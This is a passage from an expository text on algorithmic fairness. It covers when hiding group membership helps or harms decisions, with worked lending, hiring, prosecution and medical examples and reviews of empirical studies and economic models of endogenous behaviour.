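Many inputs are both proxies for group membership and real evidence about the outcome, and hiding the group distorts the weight a model gives them. Suppose 70% of homeowners and 60% of renters repay their loans in group X, and 50% and 40% do in group Y, so owners repay 10 percentage points more often in both groups. Four in five X applicants own their homes, compared with one in five Y applicants. If the groups are the same size, a model without group membership as an input predicts that 66% of owners and 44% of renters will repay. The gap is 22 points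 instead of 10 because owning a home is now also a proxy for belonging to X. The model underestimates the repayment rate of X renters by 16 points and overestimates that of Y owners by 16.

Hiding group membership can also harm the group with the better record. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in future. A risk score that leaves out sex therefore overstates the danger women pose, and judges who rely on it may detain some women needlessly.

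A decision maker who wants to help a particular group may respond to a ban by seeking out proxies. A college that wants more Y students but can't ask who they are might put less weight on an exam in which X students do better. It would then admit weaker students from both groups. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, cite models by Lundberg and by Chan and Eyster in which a ban on using group membership leads organizations to rely on proxies in ways that reduce both efficiency and equity. (Such a college doesn't have a group-blind payoff. Employers without any such aim may also fall back on proxies, for instance under "ban-the-box" rules against asking about criminal records, which may affect how much applicants invest in skills as well.)

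### When a ban on group membership is worse for everyone

People disagree about how much accuracy to give up for equality. Liang and colleagues look for cases in which banning the use of group membership is a mistake whichever view one takes. They define each group's error as the average loss from wrong decisions about its members. One pair of errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the two errors is no wider, and at least one of these three figures is lower. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

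This frontier contains the favourite outcomes of people with very different values. A utilitarian wants the lowest total error. A Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the lowest error for the worse-off group. An egalitarian wants the smallest gap between the groups' errors.

The shape of the frontier depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed. This is determined by comparing the two groups' errors under the rule that is best for X and the rule that is best for Y, where both rules use only those inputs. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error than the other under its own best rule, and group-skewed if one group has the lower error under both rules. Inputs tend to be balanced when they mean different things in the two groups. For example, Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address may be a good sign among rich borrowers,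 who move for better jobs, and a bad one among poor borrowers, who move because of evictions. Inputs tend to be skewed when they measure one group better than the other.

The credit check in the running example is group-balanced if we measure errors by the reviewer's own losses, which are 2 for refusing someone who would have repaid and 3 for approving someone who defaults. Average loss in X is lowest when the reviewer approves everyone with a good report, at 0.50 compared with 0.56 in Y. Average loss in Y is lowest when she refuses everyone, at 0.40 compared with 1.00 in X.

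When inputs are strictly balanced in this way, Liang and colleagues prove that hiding group membership leaves every designer whose values fit their framework worse off. The designer is a regulator who controls what a reviewer sees but not what she decides. The regulator can also blur information instead of removing it. In 1997, for instance, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee test scores in bands instead of exact figures.

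In the running example, a regulator who sees group membership could mark all 50 X applicants with good reports and 20 of the 32 Y applicants with good reports as "recommended", and show the reviewer only the marks. About 71% of the recommended applicants would repay, so the reviewer approves them. The loss is then 0.50 in both groups, so the gap disappears. Compared with hiding group membership altogether, X is no worse off and Y's loss falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

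But the regulator achieves this improvement by denying loans to 12 Y applicants, six of whom would have repaid. This counts as a gain for Y only because the error measure counts each default as an error for the borrower's group, weighted by the lender's loss. Someone who thinks a qualified person's access to credit matters more than the lender's losses would weight the errors differently, and the result might change. The theorem covers many views about how to balance two groups' errors, but it takes the definition of an error as given.

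The theorem also doesn't imply that showing the reviewer everyone's group is better than hiding it. The losses are 0.50 and 0.40 if she sees the group, a gap of 0.10, and 0.50 and 0.56 if she doesn't, a gap of 0.06. An egalitarian choosing between these two policies would hide the group. The benefit for every designer comes from being able to use group membership selectively.

Skewed inputs lead to a different result. In the earlier example, half of each group is qualified and the signal is right for 80% of X and 60% of Y. If all mistakes count equally, following the signal is best for both groups and gives error rates of 20% for X and 40% for Y. A utilitarian and a Rawlsian would both choose this, so neither gains from access to group membership. An egalitarian does gain, because he can add noise to X's signals alone and bring both error rates to 40%. Without group membership, he can close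 the gap only by making the signal worthless for everyone, which raises both error rates to 50%. A ban on using group membership therefore hurts people who care most about equality the most, though many people would not accept worse decisions about X for the sake of equality.

Liang and colleagues checked two well-known healthcare datasets and found that neither was strictly balanced. One was skewed, and in the other the best points for each group had equal errors. The case in which a ban hurts everyone is therefore possible but may not be typical. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides statistical tests that an institution can apply to a sample of its own records to check whether excluding an input is optimal.

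Banning the use of group membership can also lead a designer to exclude other useful evidence. If designers may use group membership, then under mild conditions excluding a useful test score makes every designer worse off, because they could instead report scores selectively, for example only for outstanding students from the disadvantaged group. If they may not use it, a designer who cares enough about equality may prefer to drop the test. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a test identifies who is qualified without error in one group but is right only 60% of the time in the other. Using the test gives error rates of 0% and 40%, while ignoring it gives 50% in both groups, so an egalitarian who can't treat the groups differently chooses to ignore it.

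### The cost of guessing

A designer may want to enforce fairness with a rule that doesn't use group membership, as many institutions must for legal reasons. Suppose the goal is to give qualified people from both groups nearly the same chance of approval. If the rule can use group membership, the designer can set a slightly lower cutoff for group Y. Otherwise, the designer has to lower the cutoff for people whose other characteristics suggest they might belong to Y.

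The less accurately the decision maker can guess group membership from location, the more additional applicants it must approve to narrow the gap in true positive rates. Suppose 80% of qualified Y applicants and 20% of qualified X applicants live in the south. Approving another 10% of the qualified southerners raises Y's true positive rate by 8 points and X's by 2, which narrows the gap by 6 points. If the figures are 55% and 45% instead, the same measure narrows the gap by only 1 point. Closing a five-point gap would then require approving another 50% of the qualified southerners, along with many unqualified ones.

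*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* derives a general result about this loss of accuracy. A fair rule shifts its decision boundary away from the most accurate one. If the rule can use group membership, the shift stays within a fixed limit however strict the fairness standard is. Without group membership, the shift can grow in inverse proportion to the allowed gap between groups, so halving the gap can double the shift. The rule must then also rely on guesses about who belongs to which group, and any errors in those guesses carry over to its decisions.

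One simulation used 1,000 cases to train a decision rule and another 1,000 to adjust it. The rule had to keep the gap in true positive rates between groups within a set limit about 95% of the time. With a limit of 20 percentage points, the rule that used group membership made mistakes in 17.0% of cases, and the rule that didn't made mistakes in 25.3%. With a limit of 8 points, the error rates were 18.3% and 31.2%. More data would not have closed most of that difference. Even the best possible rules, which are based on the true probabilities, had error rates of 16.1% with group membership and 26.3% without it at the 8-point limit.

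The same comparison on census records showed no visible loss of accuracy. The records covered 48,842 people, the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. Both rules were wrong about 15% of the time at every limit tested. Two likely reasons are that marital status and other inputs help reveal a person's sex, and that the most accurate rule was already fairly close to the standard, so it needed little adjustment. The simulation shows that a loss of accuracy is possible, but an institution would have to repeat the comparison on its own data to learn whether one would occur there.

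### Taking names off conference papers

In these calculations, reviewers use group membership correctly. Experiments can show whether real ones do.

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, randomly assigned 245 reviewers at a computational neuroscience conference either to see authors' names or not. Two reviewers from each group read a two-page summary and a short description of each of 657 submissions and scored it from 1 to 10. Because all four reviewers judged the same text, a systematic difference between the two groups' scores had to come from the names.

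Reviewers who saw names scored students about half a point lower than more senior applicants. Hiding the names reduced that gap by more than 60%. If the conference had relied only on reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than others with similar traits. With only blind reviewers, that gap would have been about 1 percentage point.

The results for prestige were weaker. Hiding names reduced the score gap between applicants from top-20 universities and others by about 30%, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Hiding names made almost no difference to acceptances at the conference's actual acceptance rate of about 60%. At a hypothetical rate of 30%, blind review would have cut a 17-point gap by 10 points. The effects on men and women were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

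Uchida then looked up each paper five years later. Blind scores predicted citations as well as scores from reviewers who saw the names, and the papers each group would have accepted were about equally good. The data ruled out a loss from blinding of more than about five citations per paper. A reviewer who cared only about quality and used names correctly should have chosen better papers when she could see the names.

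In a second experiment in 2024, reviewers at the same conference predicted each paper's citations and publication, and rated how good each talk would be. According to VoxEU's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), excessive pessimism about students' papers and a belief that students would give worse talks could explain the whole student gap. A reviewer can hold both beliefs without disliking students. If she values good talks equally from everyone, her payoff is group-blind, even if she guesses wrongly who will give one. Such beliefs did not explain the gap by university, which fits a simple preference for prestigious institutions.

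Blind reviewers might have recognized some authors, but the results were similar when Uchida considered only the 83% of papers that were not available online during the review. A bigger limitation is that neither students nor people at less famous universities are a protected group. The experiment shows that hiding names can correct mistaken beliefs without lowering quality, but it doesn't show that hiding race or sex would do the same.

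### Anonymous CVs in France

A French trial of anonymous CVs had the opposite of its intended effect. A 2006 law required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* describes the trial, which the state employment agency ran in 2009 and 2010 in eight of France's roughly 100 departments. The agency invited firms to take part, and 62% agreed. It picked suitable candidates for each job, then randomly sent the firm either ordinary CVs or ones without names, ages, addresses and other personal details.

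Minority candidates here were immigrants, children of immigrants and people living in deprived neighbourhoods. Their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of other candidates with ordinary CVs, and about 13 points lower with anonymous CVs. The gap in hiring also grew, by 3.7 points.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, attribute this to two things. Firms chose whether to take part, and those that did tended to be well disposed towards minority candidates already. Anonymity also stopped employers from making allowances for bad signs. An employer who knows that a candidate comes from an area with few jobs may not hold a year out of work against her, but one who can't see where she lives has to treat that year as he would for anyone else. Such gaps were more common among minority candidates.

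The second explanation doesn't require an employer who favours minorities. If a gap in employment is weaker evidence about ability for people who face discrimination or live far from jobs, an employer who cares only about ability should give it less weight for them. Hiding group membership prevents that adjustment, which is the distorted-weights problem again, but here it harms the disadvantaged group.

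The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. J-PAL warns that a compulsory scheme might work differently, since it would include firms that discriminate against minorities and would never volunteer. So although the trial is good evidence against a voluntary scheme, it is weak evidence about the effects of a compulsory one.

### Taking race out of police reports

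American prosecutors usually decide whether to charge someone after reading a written police report. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) built a program that removes direct mentions of race from these reports, as well as names, hair and eye colour, and locations. It also removes police officers' names, because prosecutors may remember which officers work in which areas. The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the redacted report, then sees the full file and makes a final one. If the two differ, she has to explain why in writing.

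To test the program, an expert reader estimated the probability that each redacted case involved a Black person. The reader's estimates had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a statistical model given only the alleged offences. Prosecutors need to know the alleged offences, so the program couldn't remove them, but it had removed most of the other information that could indicate race.

Charging rates hardly changed, either overall or by race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had expected this, because they had found little sign that prosecutors in that county treated similar cases differently by race. Practical constraints also prevented a fully randomized trial. The pilot shows that redaction is feasible, but not how much it would help in an office with serious racial bias. Redaction at this stage also can't undo a biased decision about whom to stop or what to write in the report.

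The Computational Policy Lab's *Blind charging* page describes pilots in San Francisco and Yolo County. Without waiting for more evidence, California then passed a law in 2022 that required prosecutors to adopt race-blind charging by 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) sets out a similar two-step process and requires offices to make anonymous data available for research. Certain crimes are exempt.

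Race-blind charging has taken time to put into practice. The San Bernardino County District Attorney began on January 1, 2025 with cases from a single police agency in which the suspect was not in custody. One city and two counties have brought a claim over the work the law requires of local prosecutors. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) contains a proposed decision on that claim for a hearing in August 2026.

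A randomized trial could provide stronger evidence than the pilots. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), in *Blind Justice*, registered one to test whether redaction reduces bias, whether it changes charging rates for everyone, and how much of prosecutors' time it takes. Arnold Ventures' *Blind Justice RCT* page lists offices in Missouri, Washington and California as the sites. The trial may be especially useful if it includes offices where race affects charging more than it seems to have in the first pilot.

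### Race in medical risk estimates

In medicine, hiding a patient's group can lead to missed diagnoses. Asian Americans tend to develop type 2 diabetes at a lower body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) than white Americans do. A later edition of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper shows that a diabetes screening model based on age and BMI but not race therefore underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients.

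Suppose a clinic offers a blood test to anyone with at least a 1.5% chance of undiagnosed diabetes. Among patients of a certain age and BMI, the risk is 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, and one in ten is Asian. A model without race estimates a 1.15% risk for all of these patients, so the clinic tests none of them. The Asian patients miss a test they should get under the clinic's own standard, and the white patients gain nothing. Blending into the larger group could help the smaller group in the lending example because its members were less likely to repay, but it hurts the smaller group here because their higher risk is a reason to offer the test.

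Others want race taken out of medical formulas. In 2020, Darshali Vyas and colleagues argued in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that many such adjustments lack good evidence or a plausible causal explanation, and may direct care away from patients who already get less of it. One example was a widely used equation that estimated kidney function from a blood test and raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. Under American rules, patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20. A Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 would get an adjusted estimate of 20.9, so she could not start building up waiting time until her kidneys got worse.

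In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended estimating kidney function with an equation that doesn't include race. It also recommended wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on the characteristics that the race adjustment was meant to capture. As with thin credit files, better measurement can reduce the need to know someone's group.

The diabetes estimate can be checked against blood tests within each group, and omitting race makes it less accurate for both groups. The kidney adjustment, by contrast, applied a single multiplier to everyone recorded as Black, including people of mixed ancestry, and an overestimate of kidney function could delay treatment. But a race-free equation may still be inaccurate for some people, so a hospital that adopts one should compare its results with direct measurements in each group. To do that, it needs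 to keep a record of race even if the equation doesn't use it.

### Conditions for hiding or showing the group

Hiding group membership is most promising when reviewers probably misuse it and the rest of the file means much the same for everyone. This was true of the conference, where reviewers underrated students and the summaries contained enough information to judge a paper. An institution should also check that reviewers can't infer the group too easily from the remaining inputs. If they can infer it from a postal code, the institution can remove the code, provided it gives little other information about the applicant.

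There is a stronger case for showing the group when the same evidence, such as a given BMI or a year out of work, means different things for different groups. The case is stronger still if reviewers use the group mainly to give disadvantaged people the benefit of the doubt. The effect of hiding the group also depends on the cutoff. In the running example, hiding it gets 32 Y applicants approved at a cutoff of 0.6 but gets 50 X applicants refused at 0.7, so a lender should calculate the effect before adopting the policy.

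An institution can also use the group to calculate a calibrated score, then give reviewers the score without the group. This keeps the information and makes it harder for a prejudiced reviewer to act on her dislike. But a reviewer with a group-blind payoff will decide just as she would if she saw the group. In the running example, Y applicants with good reports would have a score of 50%, and she would still refuse them. If the institution wants them to get loans, it has to leave group membership out of the score too and accept the lower average payoff of 0.17.

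An institution that doesn't know how its reviewers use group membership can find out with Uchida's design. It sends the same files to some reviewers with identities and to others without, then compares the decisions and how well they predict later results. This is easiest when the results are visible for everyone, as with citations, which can be counted even for rejected papers. A lender can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it would have to approve some borderline applicants at random or, like Blattner and Nelson, look at how refused applicants handled their other debts.

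## Allowing for people who change their behaviour in response

In the calculations so far, each group's base rate was fixed, so the reviewer's decisions could not change how many people were qualified. That makes sense if she is judging something that already exists, such as a disease. But people may train, save money or obey the law partly because they expect a reward. In that case, as in Arrow's theory, a reviewer's low opinion of a group can help cause the low base rate that seems to justify it.

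### How a decision rule produces a base rate

Penn and Patty model people who choose whether to "comply", which could mean repaying loans, acquiring a skill or obeying the law. Suppose approval is worth r to a person and complying costs her c. If she complies, her chance of approval is the true positive rate (TPR), so she can expect r × TPR − c. If she doesn't, her chance is the false positive rate (FPR), and she can expect r × FPR. She therefore complies if

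c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

Costs vary from person to person, and they are negative for people who would rather comply anyway. If H(t) is the share of a group whose cost is at most t, then

base rate = H(r × (TPR − FPR)).

A rule that approves everybody, nobody or a random selection makes TPR and FPR equal. Under such a rule, the only people who comply are those who would have complied without a reward.

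The running example fits this formula. Suppose a loan is worth 10 to an applicant and the reviewer approves everyone with a good report, so TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%. Complying is then worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 6. If the cost of complying is spread evenly from 0 to 12 in group X and from 0 to 30 in group Y, 50% of X and 20% of Y comply, which are the base rates used earlier.

But those base rates last only as long as good reports lead to loans. A reviewer with a cutoff of 0.6 who sees group membership refuses everyone in Y. Y applicants then gain nothing by complying, so Y's base rate falls to 0. If she can't see group membership, good reports still lead to loans and the base rates don't change. Hiding the group still lowers her payoff, but it now also keeps a fifth of group Y complying.

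### How identical groups become unequal

In that example, complying was harder for Y from the start. Coate and Loury show that the same thing can happen to groups that start out identical. In their model, employers assign each worker to a routine job or a better one, and they want to give the better job only to workers who have acquired a skill. The employers' payoffs, the accuracy of the signal of skill and the range of training costs are the same for both groups. Employers' beliefs about a group determine how good a signal they demand from its members, which in turn determines how many members train. An equilibrium is a belief that is correct once workers have responded to it.

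Suppose the employers have the reviewer's payoffs and the same 80% accurate signal, the better job is worth 16, and training costs range evenly from 0 to 12 in both groups. If employers believe that 80% of X have trained, they give the better job to X workers with positive signals. Training raises a worker's chance of a positive signal from 20% to 80%, so it is worth 16 × 0.6, or 9.6, and 80% of X train. If employers believe that nobody from Y has trained, they give no Y worker the better job, so nobody from Y trains. Both beliefs are correct, and neither involves dislike of Y. Any belief that less than 27% of Y have trained leads to the same result, because even after a positive signal, the probability that a Y worker has trained is below the cutoff of 0.6.

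Coate and Loury's signals vary continuously, which allows less extreme outcomes. Workers gain most from training when the standard is moderate, because untrained workers also get the job if the standard is very low, and hardly anyone gets it if the standard is very high. Several base rates can therefore be self-confirming, and Coate and Loury prove that at least two are above zero if the job is valuable enough to workers or a good assignment is valuable enough to employers. Employers and workers are both better off at the higher one.

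An employer who understood this still couldn't fix it alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's generosity hardly changes their incentives. A worker might get around the problem by posting a bond that she would forfeit if she proved unqualified, but the model doesn't allow such contracts. An employer who concludes from the workforce that Y's members are naturally less able is wrong about the cause, even though her prediction about the next Y applicant is accurate.

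### Requiring equal selection rates

A group-unaware rule would give both groups the same incentives, and so the same base rate. Coate and Loury doubt that a regulator could enforce such a rule, because the regulator would have to see everything employers based their decisions on. They study a requirement that is easier to check, under which employers must give the better job to the same share of each group.

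This can work, but it can also lead to what they call a patronizing equilibrium. Suppose there are twice as many X workers as Y workers in the last example. Employers could meet the requirement by giving the job to Y workers with positive signals and to a third of those with negative ones:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job if trained | 80% | 87% |
| Chance of the job if untrained | 20% | 47% |
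| Value of training | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Share who train | 80% | 53% |
| Share who get the job | 68% | 68% |

Employers correctly believe that Y workers are less likely to have trained, so they keep a lower standard for Y, and that lower standard is why fewer Y workers train. This is still much better for Y than having no trained workers. If the government then lifted the requirement, employers would refuse Y workers with negative signals, and Y's base rate would rise to 80%. But if Y's base rate were still below 27% when the requirement was lifted, employers would go back to refusing everyone from Y. Coate and Loury also find cases in which the requirement worsens employers' opinion of the disadvantaged group.

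Their rule of thumb is that the requirement will end the inequality if employers learn little from signals, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the equal outcome but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than the model predicted.

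### Decisions that are accurate for the people they harm

When employers refuse everyone from Y and nobody from Y trains, every decision about Y is correct. In X, employers misjudge a fifth of workers. An auditor who compared accuracy would conclude that the employers treat Y better.

In Patty and Penn's general version of this example, a rule refuses everyone from one group and follows the signal for the other. If nobody in the refused group wants to comply for its own sake, the rule makes no mistakes about that group. Members of the other group are all better off, even though the rule sometimes misjudges them. With an 80% accurate signal, even those who make no effort have a 20% chance of the reward.

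Aiming for accuracy can even create the inequality. Penn and Patty's slides, *Algorithmic Classification*, consider a designer who wants as many correct decisions as possible and values them equally in both groups. The average cost of complying is 0.5 in one group and 0.75 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Without incentives, 31% of the low-cost group and 23% of the high-cost group comply.

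Noisy signals matter less when nearly everyone in a group behaves the same way, because the designer can usually guess correctly without them. The most accurate rule for the low-cost group approves people with fairly good signals, which raises compliance to 85%. For the high-cost group, the most accurate rule approves only people with very bad signals, which punishes compliance and lowers it to 13%. The designer's payoff is group-blind, and the groups started only eight points apart. The designer is right about 80% of the time in both groups, but approves about 84% of the low-cost group and 7% of the high-cost group.

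### Envy freeness

Envy-freeness is a fairness standard that would expose this kind of harm. Patty and Penn (2023) call a rule envy-free if nobody who knows her cost of complying, but hasn't yet received a decision, would do better in the other group. A Y worker whom every employer will refuse would clearly do better in X.

With two possible decisions, envy freeness is equivalent to error-rate balance if people's payoffs don't depend on their group and each group contains some people who comply and some who don't. People who comply get r × TPR − c, so those in the group with the lower TPR would envy the other group. People who don't comply get r × FPR, so the same is true of them if FPR differs. Envy freeness therefore requires both rates to be equal across groups. Conversely, if both rates are equal, changing group wouldn't change anyone's payoff, so nobody envies the other group.

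Equal incentives alone don't achieve this. Suppose applicants in group X have an 80% chance of approval if they comply and a 20% chance if they don't, while in group Y the chances are 70% and 10%. Complying adds 60 percentage points in both groups, so people who find it equally burdensome will behave the same way. But a Y applicant's chance is ten points lower than an X applicant's whether or not she complies.

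The equivalence fails when there are three or more possible decisions. Suppose a college awards some students a scholarship and assigns the rest to one of two courses, and students care only about the scholarship. If the college awards scholarships equally accurately in both groups but assigns Y's other students to courses at random, nobody envies anyone, even though the college makes more mistakes about Y.

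Envy-freeness also ignores differences in costs between the groups. In the running example, approving everyone with a good report is envy-free, although 50% of X and only 32% of Y get loans. An X applicant and a Y applicant who both have a cost of 10 are in the same position, but more Y applicants have costs that high. Patty and Penn mention a stricter version, closer to John Rawls's philosophy, in which people compare the groups before they know their own costs. They note that it is often impossible to satisfy when costs differ between groups.

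### A court that wants to minimize crime

Error-rate balance can also result from a goal unrelated to fairness. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, model a court that aims only to reduce crime. A "positive" is now a conviction, so TPR − FPR is how much committing a crime raises a person's chance of conviction. People are less likely to commit crimes when this difference is large. Crime may tempt one group more than another, for example because its members have fewer chances of legal work.

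The court reduces crime most by making TPR − FPR as large as possible in each group. To do this, it convicts whenever the evidence would be more likely if the person were guilty than if they were innocent. This standard doesn't depend on how tempted a group is, so if the evidence is equally good in both groups, the court uses the same standard for both and their error rates are equal.

A court with a single cutoff for the posterior probability of guilt would behave differently. Suppose incriminating evidence turns up against 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people, and 10% of X and 30% of Y commit crimes. The evidence then implies a 31% chance of guilt in X and a 63% chance in Y. A judge who convicts when guilt is more likely than not will convict only people from Y. Members of X then have nothing to fear from the court, so more of them will commit crimes. Jung and colleagues explain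 that a group's crime rate is useful evidence about its members, but no member can control it. Punishing people partly for their group's crime rate weakens the link between what they do and what happens to them.

The main objection to this court is that it ignores the harm of punishing innocent people. In the example, it convicts a fifth of innocent people, and 69% of the people it convicts from X are innocent. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt would deter less crime, and the theorem does not guarantee that its error rates would be equal.

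The result still holds when police search one group more often than the other, as long as the error rates cover only the people searched. It doesn't generally hold when the evidence is more accurate for one group. If the evidence is right 80% of the time in X but only 60% in Y, the largest possible TPR − FPR is 0.6 in X and 0.2 in Y. To balance the error rates, the court would have to decide enough X cases at random to reduce the difference there to 0.2. Crime would then rise in X without falling in Y.

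### Closing the gap with unequal rewards

Error-rate balance and predictive parity no longer conflict if the groups' base rates are equal. Penn and Patty prove that, in their model, an institution can always make the base rates equal if it can change the reward for each group.

In their method, the institution first equalizes error rates, if necessary by randomizing some decisions about the group with better evidence. It then adjusts the rewards until both groups comply at the same rate. Since error rates and base rates are now equal, approved people are equally likely to have complied in both groups.

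In the paper's main example, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Suppose TPR is 80% and FPR is 20% in both groups. The table shows how many people comply at different rewards.

| Reward in X | Reward in Y | X complies | Y complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.67 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.67 | 3.33 | 84% | 84% |

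Equal rewards can't close the gap because, at any given reward, more people in X have a low enough cost to comply. A reward 1.67 higher in Y exactly offsets this difference. In the third row, 80% of approved people in each group comply, and in the fourth row 95% do.

Approval is then worth different amounts to the two groups. A lender might have to offer Y borrowers a lower interest rate than X borrowers who receive the same decision, and X borrowers could reasonably complain. Penn and Patty compare this to means-tested benefits and to fines that rise with income, but don't argue that such differences are always justified. Lowering Y's costs by 1, perhaps through free training, would have the same effect on behaviour without unequal rewards, but they point out that an institution may be unable to observe or change people's costs.

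Equal rewards are enough if the two cost distributions cross at a positive value. Suppose X's costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while Y's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply, as before, but X now has more people with very high costs. In both groups, 84% of people have a cost of at most 2, so a reward of 3.33 for everyone makes 84% of each group comply. The institution has to choose the right reward, though, because at a reward of 2, compliance is 73% in X and 58% in Y.

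If the distributions cross only at a negative value, equal rewards produce equality in an absurd way, by punishing people for getting approved. Suppose Y's mean cost is −1 and X's costs are unchanged, so that 84% of Y and 50% of X would comply without incentives. The only equal reward that closes the gap is negative, and it lowers compliance to 16% in both groups. Penn and Patty therefore add the condition that a rule must not make any group comply less than it would without incentives.

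In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) also find that a policymaker can satisfy several conflicting standards by steering groups towards equal base rates. They study the long run, in which workers gradually leave and new ones decide how much skill to acquire. Penn and Patty assume instead that differences in costs and evidence persist, so the unequal rewards may have to be permanent. Neither approach helps with past behaviour, such as a defendant's criminal history.

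### Hiding criminal records from employers

A reviewer with accurate beliefs can never gain from knowing less when applicants' behaviour is fixed, but she can if her ignorance changes what they do. "Ban the box" policies, named after the conviction checkbox on application forms, prevent employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, examine how these policies affect an employer who cares only whether a worker is qualified.

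Suppose the employer pays each worker 10 and gets 20 from a qualified worker and nothing from an unqualified one, so she hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be qualified. Training costs 6 for 40% of applicants without records and for 20% of applicants with records, and more than the wage for everyone else. Applicants take a test whose result is pass, fail or unclear. Unqualified people never pass and qualified people never fail.

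The employer hires everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so she only has to decide about applicants with unclear results. If she is lenient and hires them, training raises a person's chance of a job by the probability that an unqualified person fails. If she is strict and rejects them, training raises it by the probability that a qualified person passes.

For many entry-level jobs, showing that someone is unsuitable is easier than showing that they are suitable. Suppose 80% of unqualified people fail, but only 40% of qualified people pass. Training is then worth 8 if the employer is lenient and 4 if she is strict, so people train only if they expect leniency. If she can see records, she is lenient with applicants who have none and strict with those who have one. She is strict because even if everyone with a record who could train did, only 43% of those with unclear results would be qualified.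 So nobody with a record trains, and she hires none of them.

If half the applicants have records and the employer can't see which ones, 56% of unclear results come from qualified people. She is therefore lenient with everyone, and applicants with records start to train. For every 100 applicants with records, she hires 20 qualified workers and 16 unqualified ones, and gains 40. Both she and these applicants benefit, and nobody loses. She couldn't have achieved this by promising leniency, because once those applicants had trained, she would have done better by breaking her promise.

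The outcome depends on who applies. If four in five applicants have records, only 49% of unclear results would come from qualified people, even if everyone who could train did. The employer is then strict with everyone, nobody trains, and nobody gets a job.

Specialized jobs may have the opposite kind of test, one that confirms real skill well but often fails to expose a lack of it. Leniency then discourages training, and strictness encourages it. An employer who can see that an applicant has no record is tempted to be lenient, so some people without records don't bother to train. Hiding records can make her strict with everyone. More people without records train, which benefits her, but they lose the leniency they used to get. (Patty and Penn's second proposition states this result backwards, but the payoffs in their proof are clear.)

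The table shows the effects of hiding records in the cases where hiding them changes anything. A pool of applicants is strong if enough of its members could train that leniency would benefit the decision maker, and weak otherwise.

| What the test does well | Pool | Employer | With records | Without records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | strong | loses | gain | no change |
| Both | weak | loses | no change | lose |
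| Exposes lack of skill | strong | gains or loses | gain | no change |
| Exposes lack of skill | weak | loses | no change | lose |
| Confirms skill | strong | gains | gain | no change |
| Confirms skill | weak | gains | no change | lose |

These results assume that employers and workers always reach the equilibrium that is best for both of them. They therefore do not cover Coate and Loury's trap, in which low expectations alone hold a group back.

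### What happened when employers stopped asking

An employer who can't see records can often still see or guess an applicant's race. Patty and Penn suggest applying their model separately to each racial group. Suppose the test works well in both directions and the employer does better by being lenient when at least half the pool could train. Of applicants without records, 55% could train, compared with 30% of those with records. If 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have records, 52.5% of white applicants and 47.5% of Black applicants could train. After a ban, the employer is lenient with all white applicants and strict with all Black ones, including those without records, whom it treated leniently before. This happens even though the employer's payoff ignores both race and records.

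Field studies have found signs of this. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) compared places that adopted bans at different times and estimated that a ban reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect. Among employers who had asked about records, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it.

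The evidence on employment is weaker than the evidence on callbacks. After correcting errors in Doleac and Hansen's list of laws, Anne Burton and David Wasser found a similar fall in employment in the survey behind the main estimate, but no clear effect in a much larger survey. Even if the fall is real, it doesn't settle whether a ban helps Black men overall. As Steven Raphael argues in a review that Patty and Penn cite, that depends on how much people with records gain, how much people without them lose, and how many people are in each group.

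None of these results tests the most unusual part of the model, which is that a ban can benefit employers by giving people with records a reason to train. Researchers would have to follow those people's training over several years to test this. The effect may also be smaller than in the model, because many bans let employers check records after making a conditional offer. Someone who expects to lose the job at that point has little more reason to train than without the ban.

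## Testing a record of decisions for group-blindness

An auditor can't see what a lender cares about. She usually has only a record of who applied, which group they belonged to, whom the lender approved and which borrowers repaid. Because a group-blind payoff leads to the same cutoff for everyone, most tests look for signs that the groups faced different cutoffs. Even a perfect test of this kind would miss some payoffs that depend on group membership, such as that of the lender described earlier, who cares twice as much about X's loans, good and bad alike, but still uses one cutoff for both groups.

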